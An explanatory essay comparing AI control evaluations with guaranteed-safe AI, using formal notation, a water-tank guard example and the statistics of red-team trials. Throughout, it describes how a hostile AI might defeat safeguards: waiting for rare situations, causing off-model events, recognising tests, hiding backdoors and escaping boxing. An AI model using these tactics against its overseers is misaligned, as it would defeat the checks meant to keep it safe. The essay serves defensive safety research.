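# Control evaluations and guaranteed-safe AI: assuming a hostile AI versus modelling its environment

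## What each approach assumes about the AI and its surroundings

Control evaluations and guaranteed-safe AI are two ways of justifying the use of an AI system whose aims nobody can check directly. In a control evaluation, researchers make the pessimistic assumption that the AI is trying to cause harm and test whether safeguards would prevent it. A red team (people whose job is to attack) stands in for the AI. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches that pair an AI with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will never cause a certain kind of harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The guarantee holds relative to a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, which makes the researchers' assumptions about the world explicit.

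Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour by hand, so nobody can find a system's goals by reading its code. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that researchers cannot inspect an AI's goals directly and that its behaviour only sometimes fits coherent principles. Watching how a system behaves also has limits, because nobody can safely stage the cases that matter most, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay on giving AIs safe motivations. Testing whether an AI would turn down a real chance to cause a catastrophe would mean offering it one. People therefore have to reason from safe situations to dangerous ones, and they may not get a second try.

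That kind of reasoning can sometimes work. Carlsmith is confident that a good friend would not commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. The inference is shakier with an AI, because its thinking is opaque and it may be working against the people who study it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that testing has already run into trouble. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked on being in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend.

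In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants from limiting what it can do, which depends on its capabilities and environment. Control evaluations and GS AI both take the second approach, to avoid relying on the AI's motives.

### Control evaluations

Safety testers usually want to know whether an AI can do something dangerous (its capability) and whether it is inclined to (its propensity). Tegmark and colleagues think estimating the likelihood of harm requires both, and say the science of measuring either is nascent. Control evaluations leave propensity out. They make the worst-case assumption that the AI may be hostile and will use whatever abilities it has against the safeguards. A policy is a rule for what an AI does in each situation, and the red team looks for an attack policy, one chosen to cause harm. The evaluators then measure how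 often the attack succeeds with the safeguards in place. They also measure how much useful work the AI can still do, because a safeguard that blocked everything would stop every attack but leave the AI useless.

Control evaluations measure the AI's ability because a result about ability remains valid even if the AI was only pretending to be harmless. If the safeguards hold against the most damaging thing the AI could do, they hold whatever its goals are. However, safeguards that fail a control evaluation do not show that the AI is hostile.

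A control evaluation tries to find the most damaging thing the AI could do, but Casper and Mindermann observe that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. The elicitation gap is the difference between the strongest attack the red team finds and the strongest one the AI could carry out. Evaluators can't tell its size from the test result.

A control evaluation makes a worst-case assumption about the AI being evaluated, which it treats as "untrusted", but it usually treats at least some of the AI's overseers as "trusted". Carlsmith, who borrows this distinction from control research, calls labour trusted when people can assume that it is not scheming against their safety efforts, and untrusted otherwise. The standard examples of trusted labour are humans and fairly weak AI systems.

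### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the family its name and defined it by three components:

- The **environment model** is a mathematical description of what the surroundings may do in response to the AI's actions. GS AI authors call it a world model.
- The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
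- The **verifier** is the procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that the specification holds relative to the environment model.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither can be proved, the guarantee may be an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally through collective deliberation. They also require the environment model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

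A model errs on the side of caution when it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Anything proved safe in the model is then safe in reality. Suppose the model lets a pedestrian step into the road at any moment. Most pedestrians never will, but a car proved safe in that model is also safe around the ones who do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in general this way. The modeller specifies a set of things a person might do, instead of predicting what the person will do, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. If the set is too broad, no moving car can be proved safe.

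Driving is one of the worked cases in the paper. The specification is a "rulebook", an ordered set of rules that can cover lawful driving as well as not hurting anyone. The environment model is a set of driving scenarios, including formal models of the rest of the car, other road users and their behaviour, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Experts write some of this and the rest comes from data. The AI is a stack of neural networks that perceive, predict, plan and steer. The verifier has to show that the whole system follows the rulebook in the modelled scenarios.

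Outside those scenarios the guarantee is silent. An off-model event is something that happens in reality although the environment model rules it out: a traffic light that a storm has twisted to face the wrong road, say, if the modellers assumed that lights always face their own. The design in the paper therefore includes monitors that check, while the car is moving, whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, with a smaller set of rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. (Simply switching off is no answer for a car on a motorway.)

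Verification can happen before deployment, or action by action while the system runs. In the second case, the verifier is part of a guard (also called a "gatekeeper" or "shield"), a trusted check between an AI and the world that passes only actions shown to be safe. In both cases, the proof relies on a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and assumptions that the proof takes for granted.

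Some properties can be proved about the AI alone, but others require a model of its surroundings. For example, an image classifier *f* may be required to keep the same label when a picture changes very slightly: for every picture *x′* within a small distance of *x*, *f(x′)* = *f(x)*. This statement refers only to the network and its inputs, so a verifier needs only the network to check it. A requirement that a car never hits anyone needs more. The network outputs a braking command, but whether the car then hits someone depends on conditions outside *f*, including the car's speed, the grip of the tyres and where the pedestrian goes next.

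Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, likewise holds that specifications about inputs and outputs are enough for properties such as robustness to manipulated inputs, but not for any physical kind of safety. One sample specification includes the environment model in its formula. The verifier compares two versions of the model under the same unknowns, one with the AI in charge and one with a controller that does nothing. The probability that someone comes to harm in the first version but not in the second must stay below one in ten thousand, and it cannot be computed without the model. How good the model has to be is a separate question, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on a scale from having no model to having one that covers all possible worlds.

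### Where the two approaches came from

GS AI grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program or machine does what its designers specified. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, trace formal verification to Alan Turing, who in 1936 gave a precise model of computation and showed how to prove an algorithm correct. Formal methods became a field in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automated solvers to check chip designs and critical software. Control engineers did similar work on physical systems, proving for instance that a robot or drone stays within a safe region. They could write the environment model by hand because they knew or controlled the surroundings.

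Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this tradition to artificial general intelligence. They built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. The idea is attractive for AI because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is enormously hard. A checker for the Metamath proof language, for example, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let a powerful AI search for proofs and trust only the checker. The plan also covered DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety and hardware that would not run uncertified code.

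In February 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, which turned the idea into a funded project. Dalrymple argued that evaluations and red-teaming give very little assurance about what they don't cover, and proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow in which no AI goes into use without a checked certificate. The plan was to demonstrate it on something like balancing an electricity grid, though ARIA has since changed course, as Ammann explains in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. The paper that named GS AI followed in May 2024. Four of its authors say the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park made them realise how similar their separate agendas were.

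Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, set out the control approach in a December 2023 paper. They assumed that a capable model might be trying to subvert its safeguards, and looked for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

Both approaches build on "boxing", an older proposal to seal a dangerous AI off from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the connection, since in their scheme a verifier must approve the AI's output before it can affect anything. The traditional objection to boxing is that a superintelligence would find a way out that no human had thought of. Carlsmith largely accepts this, and sees limits on an AI's options as most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that no degree of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible. That is true in mathematics,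 but whether it holds for a particular building, network or power grid depends on how well the environment model describes the real system.

Neither programme has delivered strong assurance for the most advanced systems. Casper and Mindermann report that quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for these systems, and that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk.

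### Two common misreadings

Like control, GS AI does not depend on the AI being well-behaved. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about how the AI was produced and what containment surrounds it. The guarantee holds if the verifier and the environment model together establish that the AI's output meets the specification, even if nobody understands the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call for designs that are safe against adversarial AI. They argue that people can check a safety proof whether or not the system that wrote it is aligned, so they can reject a false proof from a hostile AI.

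A hostile AI could still do damage if it helped to write the environment models and specifications. Dalrymple's thesis proposes using AI assistants of roughly human level for this work, with human experts supervising them and auditing every change. This caution makes sense because a short program can catch a false proof but not a false description of the world. GS AI therefore doesn't depend on the good will of the AI it guards, but it does require great care over which people or AIs write the model.

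Control evaluations also rely on a model of the environment, even though they are tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give a driving example that shows why tests need one. If a car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. Then other motorists get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The figure no longer applies, even though the car hasn't changed, because the test relied on an implicit model in which traffic stayed the same.

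A red-team test in a simulated workplace also relies on a model of the environment, though an informal one. Whoever builds the test decides which tasks the AI receives, which tools it can reach, how quickly its overseers respond and what counts as harm. If the real deployment gives the AI access to a system that the test left out, the result may not apply, just as a proof may not hold when something happens outside its model. Casper and Mindermann warn that results may depend substantially on the setup, and ask evaluators to document the environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that link their observations to real risk.

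Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Their reasoning is sound, but an explicit assumption is not necessarily more accurate. A test run on real office software picks up quirks that nobody would have thought to include in a model, while a formal model can cover countless situations that no red team would get round to trying.

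## The two guarantees written as mathematics

Control evaluations and GS AI both try to limit the probability of harm in the worst case. In a control evaluation, a red team looks for the worst that the AI could do, while in GS AI a verifier covers the worst that the modelled environment could do. Writing both claims in the same notation shows that the verifier's maximum is proved, while the red team's is estimated from a sample.

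### One notation for both claims

Let π be a policy and Π the set of all policies the AI could follow. Let θ be one way the environment could behave and Θ the set of all behaviours the environment model allows. (The letters follow *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), a paper on games between an agent and its environment.) Let *H*(π, θ) be the probability of harm when the AI follows π and the environment follows θ, given the safeguards in place.

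*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad safety plan from Google DeepMind, has a human red team play every untrusted model in a control evaluation. Suppose the red team tries a set of policies *T*, a small part of Π, and runs each one in a sample of situations *s*. The evaluators are then estimating

max over π in *T* of [average of *H*(π, *s*) over the sampled situations].

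Even with perfect measurement, this number can be lower than the true worst case. *T* may not contain the strongest attack, a problem called the elicitation gap. An average can also hide a rare situation in which harm is certain. For example, an attack that always works in one situation out of 500, and never in the others, scores 0.2%. Real measurements are also subject to chance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a limited number of trials can shift the odds of safety only so far.

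The GS AI claim about one particular AI, with policy π₀, is

max over θ in Θ of *H*(π₀, θ) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that society has agreed to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in an appendix. Their environment model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The maximum comes in because the model returns a whole set of possibilities.

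If the AI sits behind a guard, the claim can cover every policy at once:

max over π in Π and θ in Θ of *H*(π, θ) ≤ δ.

This joint claim keeps the worst-case assumption of a control evaluation but replaces the search through *T* with a proof about all of Π. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) sets the same goal for its guards by requiring the specification to hold for any strategy of the environment and any strategy of the controller that the guard permits.

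| Claim | What the AI does | What the surroundings do |
|---|---|---|
| Control evaluation | Worst of the policies tried | Average over sampled situations |
| GS AI for one AI | One known policy | Proved for everything the model allows |
| GS AI for any AI behind a guard (joint claim) | Proved for every policy | Proved for everything the model allows |

To prove the claim about one AI, a verifier has to analyse that AI, which may be a very large neural network, and repeat the analysis whenever its developers retrain it. The verifier can prove the joint claim without analysing the AI, but the guard has to check every action and will sometimes block useful ones.

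### A tank that no policy can overflow

A tank can hold 100 units of water. At each step an AI adds an amount *u* between 0 and 10, and an amount *d* flows out. If the level is *x* at the start of a step, it is *x* + *u* − *d* at the end (or zero, if that would be negative). The environment model allows any outflow from 2 to 6, and the outflow can change at every step. Harm means a level above 100, and the AI may be trying to cause it.

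The guard allows an inflow *u* at level *x* only if *x* + *u* − 2 is at most 100. Otherwise it shuts the inlet for that step.

The proof that this is safe goes by induction. Suppose the level *x* is at most 100 at the start of some step. If the guard shuts the inlet, the level cannot rise. If the guard allows *u*, then, because at least 2 units flow out,

*x* + *u* − *d* ≤ *x* + *u* − 2 ≤ 100.

Either way, the level is at most 100 at the end of the step, which is the start of the next one. So if the tank starts at 100 or below, the level never exceeds 100 as long as the outflow stays between 2 and 6.

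The proof does not depend on how the AI chose *u*. The inequality holds whether the AI chooses at random or plots with perfect knowledge of every future outflow. In the notation above, *H*(π, θ) = 0 for every π in Π and every θ in Θ, so the joint claim holds with δ = 0. A red team that tried a thousand policies against this guard would also see no overflows, but it would have learned about only those thousand policies.

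The guard is no stricter than necessary, because any inflow it blocks would immediately overflow the tank if the outflow were 2. The AI can add the full 10 units at any level up to 92, and it can still add 2 at level 100.

Looking one step ahead is enough here only because the guard can shut the inlet at any time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. That tank also holds 100 litres, takes in at most 2 litres per second and may at times let nothing out. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before the guard could stop the flow, so the guard refuses to open it when the level is above 93. If the inlet in the present example had to stay fully open for three steps, the level could rise by 8 units in each, and the guard would have to refuse to open it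 at any level above 76.

### Three guards that fail

Suppose an engineer has records in which the outflow was always between 3 and 5, and builds a guard that assumes an outflow of at least 3. This guard allows *u* if *x* + *u* − 3 is at most 100. The same induction, with 3 in place of 2, proves that no policy can overflow the tank under the recorded outflows. The guard therefore passes every test on the past data, and even a red team with unlimited time would find no failure. But the proof doesn't cover an environment in which the outflow can be 2. If the outflow is 2 when the tank is at level 100, the guard allows an inflow of 3, and the level rises to 101.

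A different engineer models the environment correctly but tests the wrong policies. This engineer's simpler rule shuts the inlet whenever the level is above 95 and otherwise lets the AI add any amount. The tested policies all keep the tank about half full, so the rule passes, even with outflows of 2. But at level 95, an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 2 bring the tank to 103. The dangerous levels are those above 92 and up to 95, which no tested policy reached.

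A more aggressive test might not have caught this either. Suppose the tank starts at level 50 and the policy adds 10 whenever the rule allows it. With a steady outflow of 2, the level climbs to 98, the rule shuts the inlet until the level falls to 94, and the next step overflows the tank by taking it to 102. With a steady outflow of 4, the middle of the allowed range, the tank never overflows, because the level climbs to 98 and then cycles between 92 and 100.

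An evaluator could test an aggressive policy in average conditions and an ordinary policy in the worst conditions, and see no harm in either test. But the aggressive policy in the worst conditions overflows the tank within nine steps. The joint claim therefore has to take the maximum over policies and conditions together.

The sound guard can fail too, if the outlet jams. At level 100 it allows an inflow of 2, nothing flows out, and 2 units spill. If the level sensor reads 100 again, the guard allows another 2 units, and water keeps spilling at every step. The proof is still correct, but it covers only outflows between 2 and 6.

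A guard that allows *u* only if *x* + *u* is at most 100 would fix this failure, because it does not rely on any outflow. It reduces usable capacity by at most 2 units. It also keeps the level within the limit during each step, whereas the original proof covers only the level at the end. Under the original guard, if all the inflow arrived before any water left, a tank at 100 would briefly stand at 102. The new guard still fails if water comes back up through the outlet or if the sensor reads low. Covering those cases would reduce capacity further. If the sensor might read 30 units low, for example, the guard would have to keep the reading at 70 or below.

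A designer can keep several models instead of widening one, and check them against what the system observes. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, argue that acting well under a single accurate model is not enough for systems in complex and varied environments. They combine changes to the models at the design stage with "runtime model falsification", in which the running system discards models that its observations contradict. In the tank, the guard could read a flow meter on the outlet and shut the inlet as soon as the meter shows no outflow. That would stop the spill after one step, but the first 2 units would still spill. Comparing water levels would not reveal the jam, because a full tank stays at 100 whether the 2 units drain away or spill.

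### The joint bound

A proof about the model says nothing about off-model events, so a statement about the real tank needs an extra term. Let *M* be the event that the surroundings stay within the model for the whole period of operation. Harm happens either with *M* or without it:

P(harm) = P(harm and *M*) + P(harm and not *M*).

While *M* holds, the surroundings are behaving like some θ in Θ, and the verifier has proved that the probability of harm is then at most δ. The other term can't be larger than the probability that *M* fails. Therefore

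P(harm) ≤ P(off-model event) + δ.

For the tank δ is zero, so the probability of an overflow is at most the probability that the outlet jams or something else breaks the model. This bound is often loose because some off-model events do no damage. For example, an outflow of 7 breaks the model but only lowers the water. Alshiekh and colleagues proved a version without probabilities, in which the system can violate its specification only after the environment has departed from its model.

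*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar calculation for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total comes to just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculations. For a guard, this means that the first term of the joint bound has to include faults in the trusted computing base, such as a bug in the guard's own code.

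With the same numbers, the joint bound gives just over one in a thousand, because it counts every off-model event as harmful. That seems too pessimistic for an asteroid, whose path doesn't depend on astronomers' mistakes, but it is about right for a hostile AI, which would look for the flaw in the model and use it.

A hostile AI might also cause the off-model event. Suppose the outlet jams about once in a million steps when water comes in gently, but a long run of full-strength inflow stirs up sediment and blocks it. All the historical data come from gentle policies, so they give a figure of one in a million, and for a hostile policy this figure is worthless. If the AI can influence its surroundings, the bound has to be

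max over π of P(harm) ≤ max over π of P(off-model event under π) + δ.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, make the same distinction between accidents and attacks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a bad software update as a shock that arrives at a time nobody chose. In an intentional attack, they write, the attacker chooses every parameter that nature would otherwise have set.

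Researchers who generate controllers automatically from specifications ran into this problem without any hostile AI. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives the example of a system that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything meets this specification. After one ungranted request, the environment violates the assumption whether it sends another request or stops sending them, and the specification then requires nothing of the system. To rule this out, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system cannot make an assumption false by its own actions. The assumption that the outlet never jams fails this requirement if the AI's inflow can jam it.

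In the tank example, the designer can either include jams in the model, as the guard that assumes no outflow does, or limit the strength of the inflow so that the AI can't cause a jam. Both remedies move risk from the estimated term to the proved one. A red team is well suited to the remaining task of searching for actions that would break the model. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include the related aim of combining several control strategies and quantifying the probability that they succeed together.

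### How quickly small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case where the model is imperfect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps relative to the model. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world for those *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, but the guarantee over all the steps is only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At one step per minute, the guarantee falls to that level in less than 17 hours. Many of the model's errors would be harmless, so the tank need not overflow with probability 63%, but the proof no longer rules that out. To keep the guarantee at 99% over 1,000 steps, *e* would have to be about one in 100,000.

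The formula also depends on what "wrong with probability at most *e*" means. Suppose a maintenance crew closes the outlet for one step, at a random moment, in every run of 1,000 steps. The chance that the closure falls on any given step is 0.001, so the formula gives a guarantee of 37%, even though the model is certain to fail during the run. The formula is correct only if *e* limits the chance of an error at each step given everything that has happened before it. If *e* is just the overall rate per step, the guarantee is only 1 − *ne*, which here is zero. The stronger reading matters most with a hostile AI, which can remember what has happened and wait for an opportunity to act.

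A shorter run has a stronger guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With *e* = 0.001, the guarantee over ten steps is 99%. A hundred such runs still total 1,000 steps, so the total risk is no smaller unless each new check catches errors that have arisen in the model.

A measured value of *e* is valid only under the conditions in which it was measured. It stops being valid when the AI changes its policy, because the new policy may lead to states that the old one rarely visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) demonstrates this with an environment model trained on data from one policy. The model's error grew as further training moved the policy away from the one that had collected the data. When the model had more training data, its error started lower and grew more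 slowly.

The same paper approximates the error under a new policy as the error on the old data plus twice a measure of how far the policy has moved. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that also combines model error and policy shift, and its model-error term grows with the square of the planning horizon. These results concern average performance, not worst-case harm, so they can't provide a safe value of *e*. They show that a figure measured under one policy needs a correction before it applies to another, but nobody knows how large that correction should be for a hostile AI.

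Optimisation makes model errors more damaging even when nobody is hostile. An AI that looks for the policy that scores best according to a model will tend to find policies whose scores the model overestimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this model exploitation, and warns that such policies can do much worse in reality than the model predicted. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot then finds a promising shortcut, which its model wrongly predicts to be safe because the robot has never met the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until there are data about them.

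The environment can also change, and Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume it will, partly because powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before.

### Robust control, games and cryptography

Engineers have long designed controllers for surroundings they don't fully know. One standard tool is the Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of moving between states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version in which the probabilities are unknown but lie within an uncertainty set. It describes this version as a game in which the agent tries to maximise its reward while an adversary called nature picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the agent. The uncertainty set plays the same role as Θ in GS AI.

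In robust control, though, the designer chooses the agent's policy π, picking the one that performs best in the worst case over θ. A hostile AI chooses π itself, and the designer can choose only the guard. A guarantee from robust control therefore covers the controller that the engineers designed, not an AI that follows some other policy.

Suilen and colleagues also explain that the result depends on what nature is allowed to do, for example whether its earlier choices restrict its later ones. In the tank, nature can pick a new outflow at every step. If the model instead treated the outflow as unknown but constant, the guard could measure it once, say at 5, and then allow any inflow with *x* + *u* − 5 at most 100. This would let the AI do more useful work, but the AI could overflow the tank if the outflow later dropped to 4.

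Alshiekh and colleagues build their guards by solving a game of this kind. The environment and the system take turns, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. An algorithm finds the states from which the system can always win, and the guard forbids any action that might lead out of them. For their tank with the stiff valve, the game has 602 states. The system also wins if the environment departs from its model. Counting this as a win is reasonable when the system only has to work in the environment it was designed for, but it also produces the extra term in the joint bound.

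Cryptographers routinely prove statements about every possible attacker. In the simplest case, two people share the result of a secret coin toss, and one wants to send the other a one-bit message. The sender flips the bit if the coin came up heads and leaves it alone if tails. An eavesdropper sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, whatever the message was, so intercepting the bit doesn't help them guess it. As with the tank, the proof doesn't depend on the attacker's method or intelligence.

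Most practical encryption has a weaker guarantee. It covers every attacker limited to a feasible amount of computing power, so it is still a maximum over a vast set of policies. It also assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, though someone may one day find a fast solution. The proof shows how to turn any successful attack into a method of solving that problem.

These proofs also hold only within a model of what the attacker can see and do. For example, if the two people use the same coin toss for two messages, an eavesdropper learns whether the messages are the same. Real attackers have often done something the model left out and so broken a protocol that had been proved secure.

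Cryptography also gives a reason to prefer a proof about the guard to tests of the AI behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor in an AI and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. An AI in charge of the tank might keep it half full for years, until a particular sequence of outflows appeared, and then add as much water as it could. Testers who did not know the sequence would have almost no chance of finding the backdoor. With the sound guard in place, the guarantee would still hold, because the induction covers every policy, including this one.

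## What testing against a hostile AI can show

Suppose a red team attacks a set of safeguards 300 times and never gets through. The safeguards may still have a flaw, but it would be very surprising if one attack in five could succeed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, simple statistics would give the highest plausible failure rate.

### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the probability that a single trial ends in harm. The probability that *n* independent trials all end without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest plausible *p* is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

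(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 300 trials produce no failures, a failure rate above about 1% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 runs of that length would be clean. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or 57 years of continuous testing at ten minutes per trial.

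The rule suits accidents, because a valve fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer is testing it, but a hostile AI can choose when to act. If an attack works in only one situation out of 500, a random sample of 300 situations will miss it 55% of the time. The 1% limit is still correct as an average, but an AI that can recognise the right situation, or steer its work towards it, can behave perfectly until then and succeed at the first attempt. The 300 clean trials put no limit on its chance of success at that moment. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers in general exploit the weakest link in a system.

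A red team's attempts also aren't independent if the team learns from its failures. If each of a hundred attempts refines the one before, the team has explored one line of attack thoroughly, and the rule of three doesn't apply with *n* = 100.

### The evidential ceiling

In July 2026 Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs published *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a system's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. The paper's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds, given a limit on the number of trials.

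Suppose that an unsafe system causes harm at rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate. A clean run of *n* trials multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−*np*/2).

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, a clean run on all of them lowers someone's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If *p* is 0.1%, the estimate falls only to about 44%.

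Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without harm can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends finding other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur does not identify which dangers are this rare, because their true rates are largely unmeasured.

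A demanding regulator reaches the limit sooner. A regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if *p* is 1%, and about 92,000 if *p* is one in 10,000.

Kaur also defends benchmarks, arguing that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The failure is stronger evidence only when the harm rate is below about 0.13%. In a control evaluation, though, a failure that the red team can reproduce matters however low the harm rate is, because a hostile AI could use the same attack again.

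The same calculation works for adaptive red teaming if harm rates are replaced with the red team's probabilities of success against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the red team would succeed 90% of the time against either system, its failure doesn't change the odds, so a high attack success rate is not enough to show that a red team's failures are informative. These figures are Kaur's illustrations.

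A campaign counts as one trial here, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Evaluators also need a positive control, a system known to be unsafe, to learn how often the red team succeeds when it should. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the success rate. In a control evaluation, a natural equivalent would be to plant known flaws in the safeguards. A team that found nine in ten of them would deserve more trust than one that found two, though planted flaws may be easier to find than those only a more capable AI would notice.

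It is an open question whether adaptive testing can find rare harms with far fewer trials than 1/*p*. Kaur suspects it cannot. If a model adopts a single strategy once it realises it is being tested, every trial reflects that strategy, so more trials add little.

Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, seven of the suites are large enough to keep its chance of giving none during the test below 5%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, none of the suites is large enough, and the model would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time. The suites are worse at comparing two models. Their chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%, and reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

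The audit measures the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, based on published estimates. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest in the audit, consists of safe prompts and measures how often a model refuses them. SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions.

The audit also assumes independent trials and a fixed rule for scoring them. Real prompts often come in families written from the same template. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 150 independent ones. Even allowing for these objections, the suites are too small to test for very low harm rates, and the overlap between prompts makes them effectively smaller.

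### Red teaming on the GS AI scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they could give.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Automated red teaming, in which a tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
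| 5 | Automated red teaming that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | A search with the same eventual coverage that tries the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | A search that also has a known limit on how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

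"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees begin at level 8 of its verification scale, where the evaluator can stop the search and know how much remains. A red team that has run out of ideas can't know how much remains, because it can't count the attacks it never thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They expect this problem to grow as systems take on harder tasks, and they point out that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A deceptive system could also look for features that occur only in tests, to tell when it is being tested.

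They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but bridge engineers had centuries of experience with stone and iron, and bridges don't deliberately cause failures, as a hostile AI could.

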